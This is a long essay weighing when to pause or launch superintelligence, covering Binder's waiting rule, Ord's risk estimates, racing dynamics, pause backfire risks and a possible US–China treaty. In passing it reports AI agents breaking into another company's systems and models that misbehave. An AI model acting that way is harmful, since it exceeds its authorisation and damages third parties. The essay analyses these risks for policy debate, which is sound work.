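Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord took up the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks. Background risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, while transition risk comes once, with the move out of it. Climbers camped on a ledge below unstable snow face a background risk every night and a transition risk when they cross the slope to a safe valley. Waiting makes the crossing safer because the snow settles, but it also adds nights on the ledge.

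Binder's 2021 model turns this into a rule for launching superintelligence. Let b be the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an irrecoverable catastrophe, p the chance that superintelligence would cause one if launched now, and r the rate at which safety work reduces p. Binder assumes that a successful launch permanently reduces b to zero.

Another year of waiting lowers the AI risk by about r × p. It also brings a chance b that some other catastrophe comes first. That costs something only if the launch would have gone well, and the chance of that is 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

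r × p > b × (1 − p).

The two sides are equal when the AI risk p = b / (b + r), so the rule is to wait until p has fallen to that level and then launch. A more dangerous world raises the level, and faster safety work lowers it. If b never falls towards zero, the rule always leads to an eventual launch, however bad the odds, because a constant yearly danger would end humanity at some point anyway.

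### How large the other dangers are

Ord's book contains the best-known estimates of these dangers. They are his personal judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction and also an irreversible collapse or dictatorship.

| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
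| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other known dangers from human activity, such as permanent dictatorship | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

Excluding AI, the rows add up to just under 9%, or about 0.09% a year. Suppose the AI risk is 10% today and safety work reduces it by roughly a tenth each year (a rate of 0.1). Under Binder's rule, people should then wait until the AI risk falls to 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.9%, which takes about 24 years. They would have about a 2% chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime. Their overall chance of a successful launch would be about 97%, compared with 90% if they launched at once.

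So on the impersonal view, the other dangers do not justify launching now unless safety work would reduce the AI risk by less than about 0.8% of its current size each year. But they do limit how long a pause should last. If nothing else threatened humanity, a 20-year pause would break even on Bostrom's 2003 reasoning if it lowered the AI risk by two-millionths of a percentage point. With Ord's estimate of the background risk included, the pause would have to lower a 10% AI risk by about 1.6 percentage points, roughly 800,000 times as much. Advocates of a long pause therefore need good reason to expect progress on safety.

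Ord thinks each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that even this sounds too precise, since errors of ten times or more may be possible for many of the risks. More than half of the 9% comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, and nearly all the rest from engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural disasters together account for about 0.3 percentage points. The claim that AI would make the world safer therefore depends mostly on whether it could prevent engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has yet identified.

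The total may also be too high. It is close to the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate change. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. It adds that most of these dangers would probably leave survivors. A nuclear war might kill most people, but humanity could still last for a very long time.

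Ord's figures, however, already assume that people will recognise the dangers and act against them. If people carried on as usual, he would put the total risk about twice as high. The table shows what Binder's rule recommends for different levels of background risk, assuming AI risk starts at 10% and falls at the same rate as before.

| Background risk per century | Background risk per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait |
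|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 47 years |
| About 9% (Ord) | 0.09% | 0.9% | 24 years |
| About 16% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17 years |
| About 59% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 2 years |

A launch within about two years would be justified only if the background risk were ten times Ord's estimate. At that level, civilisation would be more likely than not to suffer an irrecoverable catastrophe this century even without AI. Few people who study these dangers are that pessimistic.

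Binder's assumption that a successful launch removes all background risk also favours launching early. A superintelligence might prevent pandemics but fail to stop two nuclear powers from going to war, and it would probably speed up the invention of new weapons. If it removed only half of the background risk, people should wait about 31 years, until the risk from AI was below 0.5%.

Ord's estimates also reflect his expectation that advanced AI will be developed this century, whereas the rule requires the background risk during a pause. Without superintelligence, people would lack its help in stopping a new pandemic but also in creating one, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

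In a 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described which risks had risen or fallen but gave no new figures. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario and partly because scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the climate. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, though he noted that scientists know of no way a war with today's arsenals would cause extinction. Even a large increase in his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war would hardly change his total risk estimate, unless arsenals grew enough to make extinction possible.

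### The same rule with individual deaths

Bostrom's person-affecting formula has almost the same form as Binder's rule, but it uses each person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. On his figures, that chance of dying is 2.5%, and the acceptable AI risk is about 19% after a small correction for the deaths that would continue after a launch. If AI risk starts at 10%, it is already below that level, so the formula implies launching immediately, whereas Binder's rule implies waiting 24 years.

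The two answers differ because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than a civilisation is, and only the impersonal view counts people born during the wait as making up for those who die. On Bostrom's figures, the yearly loss from waiting is about 28 times as high on the person-affecting view. With the more realistic death rate of 0.75% a year, the threshold is about 6%, and the best wait is between four and five years.

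Someone who takes the person-affecting view should count both kinds of loss, because a pandemic that ended humanity would also kill the people alive today. Adding Ord's background risk to the 0.75% shortens the best wait from about 4.6 years to about 3.4. The other dangers matter far less on this view than on the impersonal view, since most people who die while waiting would die of ordinary causes. On the impersonal view, these dangers shorten a reasonable pause from potentially millions of years to decades.

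Governments may accept more AI risk than is good for humanity as a whole. Suppose a country thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war. By Binder's rule, it would accept an AI risk of about 9% and wait only about a year, even if it had no rivals building AI. Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique could backfire by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch, though still much too dangerous for everyone else. This could happen, but the technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was even lower.

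### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Superintelligence could also speed up economic and technological progress in general, and some economists think this alone would make humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. Slower progress then means more years at each dangerous level. If the danger eventually falls towards zero, faster progress brings humanity to safety sooner. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the end, whatever the speed of progress.

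They illustrate this by imagining a return to 1924. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If the world returned to 1924 often enough, one of the repeated centuries would end in catastrophe. Stopping technology at a dangerous level would also eventually lead to catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why the danger might eventually fall. As in Jones's models, richer people value staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The danger first rises as people invent risky technologies and later falls as they pay to control them. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra income loses its value quickly enough, that is, if γ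 is above 1.

In one worked example, the yearly danger is 0.1% today and keeps rising for about another 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would skip the danger of those ten years and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the paper's example, a general speed-up does little for humanity's chance of survival. If AI brought a ten-year jump but also carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would lower that chance. To make up for a 10% risk, AI would have to raise the chance of surviving everything else from 65% to at least 72%. A decade of growth would not do that, so the case for accepting such a risk has to rest on AI directly removing much of the other danger.

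Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model dangers that come from developing a technology. These dangers are closer to the risk from building superintelligence. If each step of development carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same at any speed. The total changes if the risk of a step depends on how fast people take it. For example, if working twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous, the work takes half as long but carries twice the total risk. If it makes each year only 1.4 times as dangerous, the total risk falls by about 30%.

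AI development probably belongs with the first of these examples, since companies in a hurry skip tests and have less time to understand one model before they build the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise this kind of risk. They think good policy would often reverse the effect, because a richer society with more to lose would spend more on safety. Their results assume that governments choose this spending well, or eventually will. They also show that if protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, speeding up everything else can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. That case is the more relevant one if research on controlling AI needs years of work that more money can't speed up.

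They would support regulating the use of dangerous technologies, and they think that encouraging vaccines while discouraging methods of engineering germs may well be better than speeding up or slowing down all research. Writers on existential risk call this differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends it as a way to reduce every source of risk at once. Pausing the most powerful AI while leaving other technology alone would be one example, provided that AI counts as a dangerous technology.

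Others think AI is a protective technology. *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* gives a simple calculation based on a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes. In this calculation, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the worst catastrophes, because the world would spend less time at risk from other causes. But the result depends on how respondents divided the danger between AI and those other causes, and they answered long before anyone could study systems like today's.

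### What survival is worth in a dangerous world

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high background risk also tends to make preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, because people who survive one danger may soon die from another.

In the simplest version of his argument, every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, R. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − R) / R. Humanity can expect about four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, because a higher risk makes the cut larger in absolute terms but leaves a shorter future to save.

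Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day of a weekend but will probably live a long life if they survive it. This person should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had.

Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity is in the position of the weekend patient. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which will end if people learn to handle their own technology. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century during the perils and a 0.1% risk per century afterwards. On those assumptions, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty.

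If the background risk stayed at Ord's 9% per century forever, humanity could expect to survive about ten more centuries, so an AI catastrophe would not deprive it of the billion years that make the impersonal case for long pauses look overwhelming. Anyone who relies on those billion years needs a reason to believe that the background risk will later become very small.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk by the very large factor required. He also doubts that richer societies will spend enough to make themselves safe. Protection against extinction benefits every country, so each has reason to leave the cost to others. Some protection is itself dangerous, since a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth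 could also deflect one towards it. Thorstad objected that in an early version of Aschenbrenner's model, the danger came from consumption rather than technology. The later version with Trammell fixes this, but it still depends on governments behaving sensibly.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one authority in charge of managing all the risks. Bostrom raised this in 2014. If AI is the best hope of ending that period, people who value the very long future have a strong reason to want superintelligence built eventually. They have no reason to hurry, since Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch would end the danger and still recommends waiting decades. Many people would also object to giving one authority that much power, which could produce the permanent dictatorship on Ord's list.

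### Whether AI would raise the other risks first

Advocates of a pause can also reply that AI will make these dangers worse before it reduces them. Ord gives a reason to expect this with pandemics. Very few people want to release a catastrophic germ, and fewer still know how. Biotechnology was already becoming easier to use without AI, but language models can teach more people how to do it, which increases the number who have both the motive and the ability.

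Bostrom shares much of this worry. In his 2026 paper he writes that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, support huge swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or make a major war more likely. He expects that if the world's death rate changes sharply around that time, it will probably rise.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI can already add to the danger of cyberattacks. But people could probably recover from the far larger attack that Amodei fears, so neither is good evidence about b, which covers only irrecoverable catastrophes. Evidence about engineered pandemics would matter much more, because they make up over a third of Ord's estimate of the background risk.

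The objection is a good reason to avoid building such systems but a poor reason for a long pause after they exist. If AI had already doubled the background risk, Binder's rule would shorten the wait from 24 years to 17, because each year of waiting would be more dangerous. In Bostrom's model, doubling the death rate from the moment superintelligence becomes possible also shortens the recommended pauses, though only modestly. A pause that starts before such systems spread would avoid this extra danger, but Bostrom suggests moving quickly at first and pausing near the end, which would expose people to it.

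The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Pausing late lets researchers study the real system, but people must then live through the pause with tools that can help make weapons. The benefit is more likely to outweigh the risk if developers can restrict access to those tools. If people could download them freely, a pause on further development would not remove them from circulation.

### Protection without superintelligence

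Humanity could get much of the protection it needs from narrower tools. Ord describes two technologies for fighting pandemics that work even when the germ is unknown. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, so it could detect a new germ as a fast-spreading sequence before anyone has symptoms. Cleaner indoor air, with better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs without much harm to skin, would slow the spread of almost any airborne disease. Neither technology would help an attacker, and both would reduce colds and flu in the meantime.

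Vaccine development has also become faster. According to Ord, developing a vaccine took at least ten years before Covid, and scientists then produced several within a year. Faster vaccines would not stop a well-designed attack at the start, but sequencing and clean air could slow it until vaccines arrived. None of this work requires superintelligence, and almost all proposals for a pause would allow it to continue.

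Better protection would also make it reasonable to wait longer for superintelligence. If these tools halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the best wait under Binder's rule would rise from about 24 years to about 26. Removing that risk would extend the wait to only about 29 years, because more than half of Ord's background risk is in his "unforeseen" and "other" categories. The best argument for superintelligence as a protector is that it might respond to a danger nobody had prepared for. This argument is also the hardest to test, because nobody can say what the danger would be or whether the superintelligence might have helped create it.

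In 2024, the leading AI systems were language models that answered questions rather than agents that pursued goals on their own. Ord suggested a middle course in which governments might be able to ban advanced agents and still use very capable question-answering systems, including for safety research. That would be harder now, because companies have since turned language models into agents and sell them widely. A ban would have to remove products that people already use, though it could still apply to the most capable ones.

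The main obstacle to protection against pandemics may be political. Many people who work on biosecurity expected a burst of spending on pandemic defence after Covid, followed by neglect. Instead, Ord writes, spending was disappointing in Britain from the start and even worse in the United States. A pause would not change this by itself, so advocates who rely on narrow tools to keep people safe during a pause should also ask for the money to build them.

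## Why not building AI also carries risks

Many advocates of a pause put the burden of proof on developers to show that superintelligence is safe before building it. This treats not building as a safe choice that needs no defense. One reason to doubt that assumption is that AI might help prevent pandemics and wars. Rivals may also keep building with less care, and a pause could itself do harm.

### No option without risk

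The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against a harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to a version like this. Strong versions require governments to restrict any activity that might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restrictions are expensive.

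Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who followed them would have to forbid every option. Long drug trials protect patients from badly tested medicines but also keep good medicines from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost of strict limits on arsenic in drinking water would force some local suppliers to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic.

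PauseAI's demand for "provably safe" AI comes close to the strong precautionary principle. Applying the same standard to a pause would require proof that no less careful developer would take the lead, that AI could not have stopped any pandemic that occurred in the meantime, and that enforcement would never turn into dictatorship. Nobody can prove those things either, so the principle forbids pausing AI as well as building it.

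The risks on the two sides need not be equal. Sunstein wants regulators to consider all of them, which is the aim of the break-even rule. He also thinks that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and that governments may reasonably pay for protection against unlikely disasters, much as people buy insurance. His weak version is enough to justify a delay of a few months, which would sacrifice little and doesn't require proof of danger.

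One way to defend the strong principle is to apply it only to irrecoverable catastrophes. Extinction is irrecoverable for humanity, whereas deaths during a five-year pause are irrecoverable only for the people who die. This narrower rule would forbid building superintelligence, and it would allow the pause only if the pause could not itself lead to an irrecoverable catastrophe. But a pause might do that by letting a reckless developer take the lead or by producing a permanent tyranny, so even the narrower rule requires comparing risks.

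Sunstein also explains why people overlook the dangers of inaction. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never received, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless. Cancer deaths during a pause would be familiar, whereas an AI disaster would be new and somebody's fault. But people also underrate dangers they can't easily picture. Until July 2026, few had seen anything like AI agents breaking into another company's systems, so the risk of building AI probably seemed smaller than it was.

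### A test for status quo bias

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6% would have switched to a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, about 58% wanted to keep it and fewer than 6% wanted the more reliable one.

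Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that either increasing or reducing some quantity would be bad needs to explain why the present level is about the best one. They apply the test to human intelligence. Many people who think that raising it would harm society also think that lowering it would, and few can say why the current level should be ideal.

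The test also applies to the speed of AI development. Someone who opposes any slowdown should be able to say whether faster progress would be better. If they reject that too, they are claiming that the present speed is about right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because investors and competing companies set that speed, and nobody chose it by weighing cures against catastrophe. Most people in this dispute pass the test. Amodei and Lifland want slower progress, and Bostrom would move quickly now and slow down near the end.

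If a medicine already prevented a third of the world's deaths, withdrawing it for five years to make an AI catastrophe less likely would lead to about 100 million deaths, and most people would want good evidence that the risk would fall. A pause in AI development that delayed the invention of such a medicine by five years would lead to as many deaths, so it should require equally good evidence. An important difference is that patients would know the existing medicine worked, while nobody knows what superintelligence would deliver.

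A preference for the status quo can also be justified. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disadvantages of changing course may outweigh the benefits, as they might if the United States switched to the metric system, and that a change may be too risky to try. They also say their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. Someone can consistently think that AI should develop somewhat more slowly and that a worldwide ban would be a disaster. The test is therefore more useful against people who defend the present pace than against those who oppose a total halt.

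### Racing against a rival

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) considers two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. In his example, the danger depends on who rushes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

| Who rushes | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the world if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Only country A | 50% | Country A |
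| Only country B | 60% | Country B |
| Neither | 10% | Something in between |

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. Carlsmith, drawing on Katja Grace's work, argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, each hunter does best by helping to catch a stag if the others will too, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare alone.

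Carlsmith doesn't specify how much each country values the different outcomes, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose country A values a world it leads at 100, a world led by country B at 40, the outcome in between at 70, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk depends on which one does. The table shows the value A can expect on average.

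| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 63 | 16 |
| A rushes | 50 | 33 |

Whether country A should rush to build AI depends on what its rival B does, even if A's values stay the same. If B is rushing, A does better to rush too, because that gives it a chance of winning and makes extinction slightly less likely. If B is holding back, rushing is a mistake, because it raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% in exchange for a somewhat better world order.

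A's best choice depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be. If A valued a world led by B at less than about 11, with the outcome in between still halfway, A would do better to rush even if B held back, and the race would be a true prisoner's dilemma. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This is easiest to defend as a reason never to stop if he thinks their victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks it would be very bad, but several times better than extinction, still has reason to want a mutual pause.

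Given the values in the table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than about 57% likely to do the same. Inspections can raise A's trust in B, and public predictions that B will cheat can lower it. Carlsmith warns that such predictions may be self-fulfilling, since each government can point to the other's suspicion as a reason to race.

The example also assumes that racing side by side adds no extra danger. If two hurried projects together pushed the chance of extinction above about 77%, A would do better to hold back even while B rushed. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever its rival does, and won't want a mutual pause either. Carlsmith points out that neither model holds for such a rival, so convincing other governments that the risk is real may matter as much as negotiating with them.

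### What one company can do

A company that stops alone can raise the overall risk of extinction if its rivals are less careful. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of extinction is 50% if the most careful company gets there first and 60% if any of the others does. The overall risk is then 57.5%, and it rises to 60% if the careful company drops out. This is the usual argument for a cautious developer to stay in the race.

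But every company can see itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. A strong competitor also makes the others hurry. If the careful company's departure slowed the field enough to cut the others' risk from 60% to below 57.5%, leaving would make everyone safer. The careful company could also publish safety research without building the most advanced models, as Carlsmith notes.

Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful leader makes its rivals more careful too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence about recruitment doesn't show whether the gain in caution is larger than the gain in speed.

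A company with a clear lead can pause without dropping out of the race. Bostrom finds this the most attractive kind of pause because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, which he puts at a few months at most. A longer pause by a single company makes most sense as an offer, like the one Irving favours, to stay paused only if its rivals pause too.

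Governments can solve much of this problem within their own borders. If every company in a country must meet the same standard before training a more powerful model, careful companies no longer fall behind by meeting it. Carlsmith compares this with aviation, where a public agency certifies aircraft without building any. He is fairly optimistic about such laws, but they don't end the race between countries, which may make governments reluctant to impose strict rules at home.

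### How a pause could backfire

Even a pause that most countries joined could do harm. Bostrom warns that research might move into secret projects or to countries that care less about safety. A law might also exempt national security work, which would shift AI development from companies to armed forces. He expects this to bring more destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater danger that someone uses AI to seize power.

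In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) similarly expects the least cautious researchers to leave first during a pause, working remotely for laboratories abroad if necessary, while governments outside the pause catch up. Safety researchers at home might meanwhile have to wait for official permission to run experiments. These effects are plausible if only a few Western countries pause. They are less of a problem for a treaty that covers every country able to build the most advanced systems, but Belrose separately objects that such a treaty is very unlikely and would be dangerous if it succeeded.

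Belrose also argued that a pause would cut researchers off from the systems they needed to study. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and Belrose thinks they learned little from their theories at that time. The pause proposed in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already about as well aligned as anyone could expect. Amodei had a similar doubt about pausing in 2023. Both arguments are weaker now that models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

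AI might advance very suddenly when a pause ended. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers might then train a far more capable model in a single step, with little chance to learn from intermediate models.

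Better algorithms could matter more than better chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over a five-year pause, chips would provide about four times as much computing power for the money. If research on algorithms continued at full speed, developers would also need roughly 180 times less computing power to reach the same performance. That research would probably slow during a pause, but a ban on only large training runs would still allow much of this progress.

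Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limits gradually. Belrose doubts they would do this well, because the decision would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Carlsmith prefers an arrangement with no single reopening, in which developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability and regulators could still stop them at the next one.

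Failed campaigns for a pause could also do damage. Bostrom worries that if governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people will stop listening to those who gave the warning. Such calls might also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize, or push companies to band together and play down the risk. Public concern has grown since the 2023 open letter, even though neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed, which is some evidence against the first worry. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

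### Enforcement, war and tyranny

The most serious of these dangers come from enforcement. Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which Belrose quotes as a sign of where a pause might lead. Carlsmith, who doesn't rule out force either, suggests that countries might build approved data centres where others could attack them, so that each side knew it could stop the other if the agreement broke down. But an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable machines could start a war.

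Belrose also fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Because that would be irreversible, it belongs with extinction, not with the ordinary downsides of waiting. If it would destroy all of AI's benefits, the break-even rule limits how much risk of tyranny a pause can justifiably add. A pause that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% would be a mistake if it added more than about a 5.3% chance of permanent tyranny, even if it had no other downsides. If the pause cut the risk only from 2% to 1%, the limit would be about 1%.

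Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, but it depends heavily on how long the pause has to last. The supply chain for advanced chips has very few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could monitor both without watching many people. Algorithms are much harder to control. If they keep improving at the recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half.

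To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as machines, and Carlsmith finds that kind of surveillance frightening. He thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years if many countries took part and tightened the limits over time. So a pause of a few years would need fairly limited enforcement, while one lasting several decades might need the kind of state Belrose fears.

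A tyranny that arose from enforcing a ban on AI would need a way to last, and a regime that really stopped AI development would give up the machines that might let it rule without people's cooperation. The danger is greatest if the enforcers exempt themselves and keep building AI in secret. A treaty could reduce this danger by applying the ban to the enforcers, dividing oversight among several independent bodies, and setting an expiry date. Racing to build AI could also lead to tyranny, by giving one company or government control of the first superintelligence, so only the risk a pause adds beyond that counts against it.

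### Reaching an agreement with China

PauseAI would address the problem of rivals with a treaty that China also signs. Its *FAQ* argues that China's government is so concerned with control that it has even more reason than others to fear AI that nobody can control. It adds that China was the only country to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety in 2023. That is weak evidence, since the mention committed China to nothing. Belrose points out that the Chinese public is among the most optimistic about AI. Still, PauseAI's reasoning fits Carlsmith's example, in which a selfish government would want a pause if it believed in the danger and trusted its rival to stop.

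Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the control of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but only nine have them today, partly because of a treaty backed by international inspectors. That treaty, however, let five countries keep their weapons and mainly restrained newcomers, whereas an AI pause would have to restrain the leaders. Belrose thinks AI will instead follow the pattern of the early nuclear era, when the major powers built the bomb as fast as they could. Countries can also break a treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a convention that banned such weapons.

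Inspection would also be harder if the treaty let countries resume building once they could show that a system was safe. To judge an American model, an international body would need to know how it worked, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to take that information back to China. Carlsmith sees this as a serious obstacle. A simple halt avoids it because inspectors only need to check that machines are idle. Bostrom describes a modest version of a halt, in which the United States and China, if neither was ahead, would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors visit their biggest AI centres.

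The United States and China are a long way from agreeing to limit AI development. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took during a Chinese state visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding after something like the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Amodei would pursue cooperation on safety while keeping export controls on chips, which preserve the American lead but also give China a reason to doubt American intentions.

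The AI Futures Project would go further and pause before negotiating. In Carlsmith's terms, the United States would try to cooperate and would race only if China refused. Even then, Lifland would have the United States build only as fast as it needed to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down to gain time.

Under the plan, the United States loses some of its lead if the talks fail. Suppose country A has an 80% chance of finishing first without a pause, and failed talks cut that to 70%. With the values from the earlier table, the attempt is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 15% chance of success. If the talks dragged on until the two sides were level, the required chance would rise to about 34%. A short pause with a firm deadline for talks could therefore be worthwhile even for a government that expects them to fail, provided it is prepared to resume development.
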